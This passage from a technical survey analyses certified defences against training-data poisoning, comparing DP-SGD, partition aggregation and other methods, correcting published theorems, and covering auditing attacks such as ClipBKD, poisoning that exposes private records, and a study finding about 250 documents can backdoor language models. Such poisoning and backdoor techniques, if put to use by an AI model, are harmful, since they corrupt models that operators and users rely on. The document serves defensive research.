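Other training methods fit the same scheme. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the dataset into N parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. If an attacker's R changes each affect one part, a randomly chosen part is untouched with probability 1 − R/N. With noise on the test photograph whose own profile is δ_b(ε), the joint profile is

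R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

With 100 parts and the same vote shares and shift of one standard deviation, the joint certificate reaches R = 20, close to the 21 for DP-SGD. Real vote shares would differ between the two methods, because each model in the partition scheme is trained on only a hundredth of the data.

The paper also considers an attacker who alters up to K training images by a small distance each, instead of adding or removing whole images. The defence adds noise to the training images, so an altered image often becomes the same noisy image as the original would have. If w is the chance that the noise fails to hide the change, the δ in the printed theorem is w times the δ for replacing all K images.

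This theorem needs two corrections. First, it calculates w from the distance that one image moves, but if K images each move that far, their combined movement is √K times as long. If each image moves by one standard deviation of the noise, w is 0.38 for one image and 0.89 for ten. Second, the printed bound can be too low when ε is negative, because δ is then at least 1 − e^ε even for a mechanism that ignores its data. Adding (1 − w)(1 − e^ε) to the bound when ε is negative corrects this. The paper's certificates for slightly altered training images need to be recalculated unless its program already makes both corrections.

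## How many poisoned records can be certified against in practice?

The certified radius of a prediction depends on how strongly the trained models agree about it, which only experiments can measure. In the first experiments with DP-SGD, the median radius for test images was roughly 90 to 130 records on two simple image collections and 3 or less on CIFAR-10. Later work with a pretrained network and better accounting could reach a radius of at most about 50 records on CIFAR-10. These radii are between 0.01% and 0.2% of the training data.

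### From votes to a radius

Liu and colleagues train many models on the same data and put confidence limits on the vote shares. If the winner's lower limit is above the runner-up's upper limit, they search for the largest r at which the certificate still holds. Otherwise, they abstain.

The main measure is certified accuracy at r, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a radius of at least r. If the vote abstains on an image, that image counts as a failure at every radius. The confidence limit for each image can be wrong with probability 0.001, so among 10,000 test images, up to ten certificates on average could rest on a wrong limit.

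When the votes are unanimous, the cap on the radius rises only slowly as the number of models grows. The table shows this for the running example, using the Gaussian approximation.

| Models, all voting for the same class | Share the votes support | Highest possible radius, about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 65 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 77 |

The cap also depends on the training run. One record has about the effect of a Gaussian shift of q√T/σ. With N records, an expected batch of L and E epochs, q is L/N and T is EN/L, so the highest possible radius is about

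r = zσ · √(N/(EL)),

where z is the normal quantile of the share that the votes support, or 2.46 for 99.3%. This gives 51 for the running example, and the more accurate formula for the shift lowers it to 50.

Longer training lowers the cap, from 50 poisoned records at 8 epochs to about 37 at 15. Making the dataset four times as large doubles the cap but halves the percentage of the data it covers. More noise raises the cap in proportion to σ, but it also makes the models less accurate and less likely to agree, so fewer images can be certified against close to that many poisoned records.

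### The first experiments

Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST and another 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 copies each of a simple network and a ResNet-18 on subsets of 10,000 images. The expected batch size was 128 throughout.

The paper compares its results with those of two other voting defences. In bagging, each model trains on a small random sample of the data, so a poisoned record affects only the models whose sample contains it. In Deep Partition Aggregation, each model trains on its own separate part of the data, so r changed records can change at most r votes. The table gives the median radius over all test images, followed by the maximum.

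| Data and network | DP-SGD, votes | DP-SGD, averaged scores | Bagging | Partition aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 127, 147 | 94, 193 | 80, 80 | 118, 125 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 89, 147 | 54, 184 | 57, 80 | not given |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 0, 10 | 0, 12 | 0, 4 | not given |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3, 13 | 3, 17 | 4, 8 | 4, 7 |

For Fashion-MNIST, the medians, 89 and 57, are a fairer comparison than the paper's most striking result, which is at r = 80. At that radius, DP-SGD has a certified accuracy of 52.21% and the best other method has 27.23%. Bagging reached no higher radius than 80 in this test, so there it can count only the images on which its models agreed almost completely.

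The paper's abstract describes its guarantees as more than twice as large as earlier ones, which is true of some maximum radii but not of the medians. On MNIST the median is only 8% higher than for partition aggregation, and with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both rival methods have higher medians. The paper also reports improvements over bagging of 56% in the median and 130% in the maximum on Fashion-MNIST. The first figure comes from counting votes and the second from averaging scores, so neither version of the method achieves both.

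The maximum radii for averaged scores are hard to explain because they exceed the maximum for votes, which is 147 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. That is presumably the cap for a unanimous vote, and averaging scores between 0 and 1 should not exceed it. If 0.7% of all possible models gave the winning class a score of 0, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them about once in a thousand times, so a valid confidence limit has to allow for such models. Unless the two versions used different training settings, the confidence intervals for the averaged scores were too narrow.

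Liu and colleagues also say that finding good values of σ, q and C usually takes a grid search. Running this search on the untrusted data would weaken the certificate, because poisoned records could influence the choice of values.

### How far the radii move under a correct group bound

All the DP-SGD radii that use Rényi accounting depend on the faulty group theorem. The theorem's error varies with the Rényi order. It is only moderate for confident votes, because the certificate then uses low orders, close to 1 for the winner and close to 2 for the runner-up.

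To estimate each corrected radius, we find the r whose true privacy loss equals the loss the theorem gives for the published radius. The estimates below keep the Rényi certificate and assume σ = 3, as in the paper's main comparisons on these two datasets.

| Published result | Published radius | Corrected radius, about |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 52.21% certified accuracy | 80 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 89 | 80 |
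| MNIST, median | 127 | 110 |
| Both, maximum for votes | 147 | 124 |

The advantage over bagging survives, but the MNIST median falls below the 118 of partition aggregation.

However, the Rényi certificate is loose. For the same models and votes, the privacy-profile certificate would raise the maximum from about 124 to about 200. At lower vote shares, both this gain and the correction for the faulty theorem are smaller. The published radii for votes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are therefore probably true, even though the proof behind them is wrong.

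The CIFAR-10 radii are harder to correct. The paper gives σ = 0.2 for its ResNet-18 comparison. If that were the noise multiplier, even the faulty theorem could not certify a radius of 13 after a normal training run, so the 0.2 is probably on some other scale.

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST radii also seem to depend on very short training. The paper does not state the number of epochs, but with σ = 3, a cap of 147 corresponds to about 270 steps, or just over half an epoch. After 8 epochs, the same accounting would give a cap of about 35.

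### Better accounting on a pretrained network

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* repeats the poisoning experiment with privacy profiles. It trains the running example's ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST for 8 to 15 epochs, with a fixed noise multiplier and batch size. To improve accuracy without weakening the guarantee, it freezes the batch-normalization layers and computes each image's gradient from 50 randomly altered copies. Freezing the layers works much better than replacing them with a private-training alternative.

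The paper reports higher certified accuracy with the profile than with Rényi accounting. The caps for the running example with 1,000 unanimous models show that much of the difference comes from the accounting alone.

| Accounting for the group | Highest possible radius, about |
|---|---|
| Rényi, faulty 2023 theorem | 32 |
| Rényi, 2026 correction | 4 |
| Rényi, binomial mixture | 30 |
| Privacy profile | 50 |

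The "corrected" Rényi curve in the paper's plots is therefore a weak baseline. Even compared with the binomial mixture, the profile raises the cap by about two-thirds, without requiring the operator to train more models.

The experiments also confirm that the certificates weaken as the number of epochs grows.

### Where partition aggregation wins

The same paper compares DP-SGD with Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 for MNIST. Both methods start from the same parameters pretrained on ImageNet, and neither certificate covers those parameters.

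If two classes share all the votes, each method needs the winner to have more than the following share:

| Radius r | Partition aggregation, 100 parts | DP-SGD, running example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 69% |
| 20 | 70% | 84% |
| 30 | 80% | 93% |
| 40 | 90% | 97.5% |

For the same votes, partition aggregation certifies more records at every radius up to its limit of 49. DP-SGD can certify more images only if its models agree more often, which is possible because each trains on all 50,000 images, while each partition model trains on only 500.

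On MNIST, partition aggregation is certain to outperform DP-SGD at large radii. With 1,000 models trained for 8 epochs, DP-SGD cannot certify a radius above about 55, while partition aggregation can reach up to 74 with 150 parts and up to 99 with 200. DP-SGD would need roughly 17,000 unanimous models to reach 74 and well over a million to reach 99.

The number of parts is a free choice that also affects how we read the earlier comparison. Liu and colleagues report a maximum of 125 for partition aggregation on MNIST, which suggests that they used about 250 parts. More parts would have raised that maximum but left fewer images for each model.

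Partition aggregation also takes far less computation to train. On CIFAR-10, it trains 100 models on 500 images each for up to 400 epochs, so together they process at most 100 × 500 × 400 = 20 million images. A single DP-SGD model also needs 20 million gradients (8 epochs × 50,000 images × 50 altered copies of each image). Training 1,000 DP-SGD models for a certificate therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

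Partition aggregation needs no confidence limits either, because its prediction is the vote of the particular models that were trained. But it doesn't protect the privacy of the training records as DP-SGD does, since the model trained on one part may memorize that part's images.

### When the test image can change too

For joint certificates against backdoors, the paper compares 10 epochs of DP-SGD with 100 parts on CIFAR-10, and 8 epochs with 100 and 130 parts on MNIST.

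Under the joint conditions given earlier, a winning share of 99.3% on noisy images allows the following highest radius on CIFAR-10.

| Change to the test image, in standard deviations of the noise | DP-SGD, 10 epochs, about | Partition aggregation, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 49 |
| 1 | 41 | 44 |
| 2 | 26 | 22 |

DP-SGD is therefore more competitive against larger image changes. Real vote shares on noisy images are usually lower, and the noise may affect each method's models differently.

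In another MNIST experiment, the attacker can alter several training images slightly, as well as the test image. The results depend on the theorem for slightly altered images, which needs the two corrections given earlier, so they are not yet reliable.

### Bounding one training run directly

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents Abstract Gradient Training, which runs alongside ordinary training and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter instead of using voting. At each step it computes how far the worst poisoned batch could push each parameter, given the possible effects of earlier poisoned batches, and widens the limits accordingly. A test prediction is safe if every network within the final limits gives the same label.

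If the attacker can insert arbitrary records, training also has to clip each record's gradient, as in DP-SGD, but it doesn't have to add noise. For a particular run, the method computes a bound on how far a few records can move the finished parameters. DP-SGD's designers had no such bound for the general case. The method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and the certificate covers the one model the operator deploys.

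The limits widen quickly. The calculation assumes that the attacker does the most possible damage to every parameter at once, which no real set of records could do. The limits are especially loose when there are more than two classes. To get useful limits, an operator often has to train with larger batches or for fewer epochs than usual.

The method also counts poisoned records per batch, not per dataset. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 images, half of them from a newly added disease class whose labels might be wrong. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch, or 10%, could be wrong. That is a much larger share than the 0.1% of the data in the running example, but the task has only two classes, the attacker can change only labels,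 and most of the network stays fixed.

On MNIST, with an attacker who flips labels, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their method did better than partition aggregation, which used an ensemble of 3,000 models.

| Method | What the attacker may do | What the certificate covers | Training cost | Main cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with voting | Add or remove r records | The most likely class over all possible runs, with high probability | Hundreds of private runs or more | Noise and clipping |
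| Bagging | Add, remove or change r records | The most likely class over all random samples, with high probability | Many runs on small samples | Few records per model |
| Partition aggregation | Add, remove or change r records | The vote of the trained models, with certainty | Similar to one ordinary run over all the data | Few records per model |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Poison up to n records in every batch | The one trained model, with certainty | Under two ordinary runs | Large batches, few epochs |

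Partition aggregation is the better starting point for an operator who cares only about poisoning. DP-SGD makes more sense if the operator also needs privacy, or if each part of the data would be too small to train a useful model.

### When the attacker controls whole users

In federated learning, many users train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of users, who train it on their own data and send back the changes. To make this private, the server clips each user's change to a maximum length, sums the changes and adds Gaussian noise. This is the sampled Gaussian mechanism with a user in place of a record.

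*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* uses this guarantee to certify predictions against malicious users, who are stronger than attackers who plant records because they can send the server any change they like. The bound still holds because the server clips the changes and adds the noise, but there is no guarantee if the server is dishonest.

The paper averages the models' confidence in each class over the randomness of training. If the winner's average confidence is F₁ and the runner-up's is F₂, the prediction is safe against any number of malicious users smaller than

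K = 1/(2ε) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

Suppose F₁ is 90%, F₂ is 5% and δ is 10⁻⁵. With ε = 1 for each user, K is 1.4, so the certificate covers only one malicious user. With ε = 0.158, it covers nine.

That matches the radius from chaining one (ε, δ) pair in the running example, because both use the same generic group rule. Using the full privacy profile instead roughly tripled the radius in that example. Federated certificates could probably improve by a similar factor if the server tracked the full profile, although the gain depends on how the server selects users.

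The paper tested its certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of tweets. Stronger privacy always improved the bound on the attacker's average success, but it helped certify predictions only up to a point, because too much noise made the models less confident. Certificates covered fewer malicious users when data differed more between users.

Estimating the average confidence requires repeating the whole federated training many times. This is feasible in simulation but much harder when each run needs thousands of people's phones.

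### Language models and reinforcement learning

Under VaultGemma's published settings, one training sequence has about the same effect as a Gaussian shift of 0.048, except on extremely rare events. This is almost the same as the effect of one image in the running example. Voting over 1,000 such models would be very expensive, but if they all chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, the vote could certify that answer against about 50 planted sequences out of roughly 12.7 billion. Three copies of the 21-record document described earlier would exceed that limit.

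In 2025, Liu, Cullen and colleagues claimed a certificate for offline reinforcement learning with up to 7% of the data poisoned. The running example's settings could not support that claim. At 7%, an average batch would contain about nine poisoned records, which could together shift the noisy sum by three standard deviations in a single step. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models tolerates a total shift of only 2.46 over the whole run. A valid certificate at 7% would need much more noise, much smaller batches, or a method that does not rely on this mechanism alone.

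## How close do real poisoning attacks come to the bound?

An accountant gives an upper limit on how far r records can shift the distribution of trained models. An attack gives a lower limit by supplying r records that shift it by some amount. In experiments, the two limits are close when the attacker can dictate gradients or choose the starting parameters, but far apart when the attacker can only add records to an otherwise ordinary training run, which is all most poisoners could do.

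### Auditing with poisoned records

Ma and colleagues had used privacy to limit poisoning. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, ran the argument backwards: if a few poisoned records change the trained models a great deal, ε cannot be small. Their audit has four steps:

1. Make a second version of the dataset in which k poisoned records replace k ordinary ones.
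2. Train 500 models on each version.
3. Apply a yes-or-no test to every model, such as whether its loss on the poisoned record is below a threshold. The threshold comes from another 1,000 models, trained only for that purpose.
4. Find a lower confidence limit p₁ for how often models trained on the poisoned version pass, and an upper limit p₀ for the others.

If δ is negligible, group privacy then implies

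ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀)/k.

The number of models limits what an audit can prove. Even if all 500 poisoned models passed the test and no clean one did, the audit could conclude with 99% confidence only that the pass rate is at least 98.9% for poisoned models and at most 1.1% for clean ones. For k = 1, this would show only that ε is at least 4.5.

A standard backdoor attack, which adds a white square to the corner of some images and changes their labels, did badly in this test. On Fashion-MNIST it never showed an ε above 0.11, even when training clipped gradients but added no noise, which makes the proven ε infinite. The attack relies on long gradients, and clipping shortens them. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed an attack called ClipBKD. It finds the direction in which the training images vary least, builds an image along that direction, gives it the label with the lowest predicted probability,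 and inserts k copies. The gradients of ordinary images hardly vary in that direction, so the effect of the poisoned copies is easier to detect even after clipping.

The table gives their best results for a small network on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, when every run started from the same parameters.

| Proven ε | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ε, at least | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.90 | 2.43 |

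The proven values are four to seven times higher. Jagielski and colleagues kept the best of four values of k, so only 96% confidence is guaranteed for each setting, not the 99% they state.

### Seeing every step, or only the final model

Later audits closed most of this gap by giving the auditor more power. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues let the auditor see every training step and choose the inserted record's gradients directly. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) showed the auditor only the final model but let the auditor choose the starting parameters. Cebere and colleagues (2025) showed the auditor only the starting parameters and the final model, but let the auditor design the inserted record's gradients in advance.

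All three audits share a statistical flaw. The auditors tried many thresholds on the same models and kept the one that gave the highest ε, without accounting for this selection. Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated this procedure on a mechanism whose true ε they knew. The lower bounds should have exceeded the true ε in at most 5% of audits, but they exceeded it in up to 19.4%. The researchers then reran the main published experiments and calculated the bounds with and without accounting for the selection.

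| Audit | Auditor sees | Auditor chooses | Proven ε | Measured ε, original method | Measured ε, valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | every step | gradients | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| | | | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | final model | starting parameters | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| | | | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere and colleagues | final model and starting point | gradients | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
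| | | | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The last column uses the valid method with the highest average, which is a mild form of the same selection. Still, these audits leave little room to tighten the general analysis of DP-SGD when ε is large.

Audits establish much less when ε is small. At a proven ε of 1, the valid bound for the audit that sees every step drops from 0.54 to 0.04. The running example would be even harder to audit, because with one inserted image and the best possible test, the pass rates with and without the image would differ by about two percentage points. An auditor would need roughly 10,000 models trained with the image and 10,000 trained without it to show that ε is above zero.

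Some audits save compute by using a single training run. They flip a coin to decide whether to include each of thousands of records, then count how many flips the auditor guesses correctly. In one such audit, with 5,000 candidate records and a proven ε of 8, Dorseuil and colleagues obtained a valid lower bound on ε of about 3.1.

Hiding the intermediate models does not necessarily weaken an attack. Suppose a planted image's gradient has full length and the same direction at every step, and the rest of training neither amplifies nor undoes its effect. In the running example, the image pushes the parameters about 8 times by one unit each, while the noise from 3,125 steps accumulates to a standard deviation of 3 × √3,125, or 168. The image therefore shifts the final model by 0.048 standard deviations, almost the same as the 0.049 for someone who sees every step. With VaultGemma's weaker noise,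 the shift is 0.021 for the final model and 0.048 for someone who sees every step, so hiding the steps helps more. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose using this linear assumption to make a rough estimate of what a final model leaks, and report that it predicts audit results.

### What an attacker can do with ordinary access

Someone who plants images on the web cannot choose gradients or starting parameters. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) studies auditors with similarly limited access, who can only insert records and see the final model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* tested several kinds of inserted image in this setting, with 400 models per audit and a proven ε of 10.

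| Inserted image | Measured ε, MNIST | Measured ε, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 2.93 |
| Image altered to fool the network | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |

These lower bounds are probably too high. The paper chose thresholds on the same models it used to compute the bounds, and it assumed a Gaussian trade-off curve, an assumption that can fail when the auditor sees only the final model. In the paper's comparison, choosing the threshold on separate models often made the bounds 3 to 10 times weaker.

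Unusual records also have more influence than typical ones. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, the measured ε was 1.15 for a digit whose colour was rare in its class and 0.04 for one with the common colour.

An audit succeeds if it detects that a record was in the training data, but a poisoner has to change the model's behavior in a particular way. Ma and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on differentially private linear models, though not on DP-SGD. The training algorithms they attacked added noise once, to either the loss function or the finished parameters. The attacker used gradient descent to search for the most damaging changes to the chosen records.

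In one experiment with 317 data points and ε = 0.1, changing ten points gave the victim an average loss of 0.60 on the attacker's test set. Changing all 317 raised it to 1.79, about three times as much. The theorem allows the loss to grow by a factor of 2.7 in the first case and about 58 trillion in the second, so it stops being informative long before the attacker has changed every point.

The attacks still did real damage when the attacker could change enough records. In medical data on 310 patients, also with ε = 0.1, the attacker pushed the model towards classifying ten chosen abnormal patients as normal. Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between their attacks and the bound. The attacks may not be the best possible, and the bound doesn't account for how the particular learner works.

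### What clipping does and what noise does

Clipping and noise might stop poisoning even when ε is too large for the privacy bound to rule it out. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong and colleagues (2020) observed that poisoned records tend to have gradients that are longer than those of clean records and point in different directions. They found that DP-SGD made models more robust even at settings with no meaningful privacy guarantee. Jagielski and colleagues, summarizing this result, describe DP-SGD as an effective defence against the attacks that existed at the time.

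An operator who relies on clipping alone assumes that the attacker has not planned for it. With clipping alone, the audit could barely detect the standard backdoor, but ClipBKD separated poisoned from clean models perfectly when training started from fixed parameters and added no noise.

The same experiments can separate the effects of clipping and noise. The table gives the measured ε for three clipping lengths. In the first two rows, every run starts from the same parameters, and in the last two, each run draws its starting parameters at random, as usual.

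| Start and noise | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start, no noise | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Fixed start, noise for ε = 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Random start, no noise | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Random start, noise for ε = 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

When training starts from fixed parameters, the noise provides the protection. The clipping length C hardly matters, because the noise is proportional to C and a smaller C shrinks the noise and the attacker's effect on the parameters equally. C matters a great deal when the starting parameters are random. Halving it at the same learning rate then halves the attacker's effect but leaves the spread of the starting parameters unchanged, so the effect is harder to detect. At C = 0.5, adding the noise lowers the measured ε only from 0.10 to 0.08.

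The guarantee has to hold even for someone who knows the starting parameters, so the accounting doesn't give a tighter bound when they are random. It is often realistic to assume an attacker knows them. The running example starts from ImageNet parameters, and an attacker who can download those faces conditions closer to the first two rows.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* adds another measure, regularly discarding the records with the largest gradients during training in a way that leaves the proven ε unchanged. In the CIFAR-10 audits above, this removed about 10% of the training images and lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the measured ε for ClipBKD fell from 2.93 to 0.

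However, an attacker who can choose gradients can use the filter to strengthen an attack. The paper describes two groups of records, one of 500 and one of 600, whose gradients cancelled each other. The filter removed one group, so the other group's gradients were no longer cancelled, and the measured ε for the whole set rose from 4.43 to 27.26. The paper reports that this attack could not be reproduced with ordinary input records, because the lengths of their gradients could not be controlled throughout training.

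### Why planted records usually fall short of the worst case

The group bound covers the case where r records all have gradients of length C that point the same way whenever they enter a batch, and every other gradient is zero. An attacker can meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

An attacker can easily align the poisoned gradients by using identical copies of one image, which have the same gradient as each other at every step. Using varied images reduces the attacker's influence. In the running example, ten images with mutually perpendicular gradients have about the same effect as √10, or roughly three, identical ones. An operator who removes duplicates therefore makes the worst case harder to reach, although near-copies may survive.

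Keeping the gradients long is harder. As the network learns to give a planted image its false label, the loss on that image falls and its gradient shrinks, until the image has little further effect on training. If its gradient averaged half the clipping length, the image would have about half the effect that the bound allows.

The other records also interfere with the attack. Ordinary images of the correct class push the network back towards the right answer, and their total push varies from step to step because the batches are random. If each ordinary image in the running example has a gradient component of about a quarter of C along the attacker's direction, the random choice of batch adds about as much variance as the Gaussian noise. ClipBKD avoids this by using a direction in which ordinary images barely vary.

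### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

A record's influence depends on the rest of the dataset, and an attacker can exploit this to learn about someone else. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) planted records to find out whether a particular image was in the training set. With 8 planted records among the CIFAR-10 training images, their attack detected 59% of the images that were present, compared with 7% without poisoning. In both cases it wrongly reported 0.1% of absent images as present.

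The attacker wants the original target to make as much difference as possible. Planting only copies of it would not achieve this, because the model would then memorize the image whether or not the original was there. Against a classifier that takes a vote among the three nearest training records, the attacker can instead plant one correctly labelled copy of the target, one mislabelled copy, and a slightly altered version that is also mislabelled. If the target is in the dataset, its vote gives the correct label a majority; otherwise the wrong label wins. The attack on neural networks follows the same principle, although a single record does not decide the result as cleanly.

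Poisoning also makes it easier to extract secrets from language models. Tramèr and colleagues needed a median of 9,018 guesses to extract a secret six-digit number from a model trained without poisoning, and 230 after they planted 64 sentences in the training text.

Differential privacy limits this harm because the guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. Detecting 59% of targets with 0.1% false alarms requires an event 590 times as likely with the target as without it, which is impossible if ε is below 6.4 and δ is negligible. In the running example, no attack could detect more than about 0.12% of targets at that false-alarm rate. Planting more records doesn't change this limit. The planted records are in the dataset whether or not the target is, so only one record differs and the one-record guarantee applies.

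### Accounting for each record separately

Most records have gradients shorter than C for at least part of training, so they have less influence than the worst case used in the privacy accounting. In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2021) compute each record's privacy loss at each step from the actual length of its gradient, and drop a record once it has used up its privacy budget. Yu and colleagues (2022) applied individual accounting to DP-SGD and found that most records had stronger privacy than the worst-case ε guarantees, while records with a high training loss tended to have weaker privacy.

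In the running example, an image whose gradient always has half the clipping length has an ε of about 0.07, compared with 0.158 for the worst case. At a tenth of the clipping length, ε is about 0.012.

These smaller values can't be used in a poisoning certificate, although they would raise the certified radius several times over. The individual value for an image limits only the effect of removing that image, not the effect of a new image that an attacker might add, and the attacker would choose one with long gradients.

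Individual values can also change when the data change. Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning most affected the records that were safest before the attack, leaving them almost as exposed as outliers. A low value calculated on clean data may therefore be too low once the data are poisoned.

Individual accounting might still help when the attacker only adds records. Those records are in the dataset, so the training program can measure their gradients, which could give a tighter limit on the effect of removing them. The operator does not know which records the attacker added, so the limit would have to cover any r records in the dataset. The program would also have to enforce the limit during training, because gradient lengths vary from run to run.

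### When 250 documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

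A group privacy guarantee is also stated in numbers of records, so we can compare the 250 documents directly with VaultGemma's limit of about 50 planted sequences for a unanimous vote of 1,000 models. If each poisoned document filled one sequence and appeared once, 250 of them could produce a total shift of 12 standard deviations. The limit for the vote is 2.46, so the proof doesn't rule out a successful attack. The shift would still be about 5 under the linear estimate for someone who sees only the final model.

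With the same batches and number of steps, raising the noise multiplier from 0.61 to about 1.5 would increase the limit to about 250 sequences, though it would further reduce the model's quality somewhat. But if the training program could sample each document up to seven times, as VaultGemma's could, 250 documents would count as 1,750 records, which is well over that limit.

Larger datasets favour the defender against this kind of attack. If the other settings stay the same, the largest number of poisoned records that can be certified against grows with the square root of the dataset's size, while the attack still needs 250. In the running example, the limit of about 50 images would reach 250 with 25 times as much data, or 1.25 million images.

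Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, without clipping each record's gradient or adding noise. Planting the same backdoor in a model trained with DP-SGD could take considerably more than 250 documents, and the number may depend on whether the attacker designs the documents with clipping in mind, as ClipBKD does for images.
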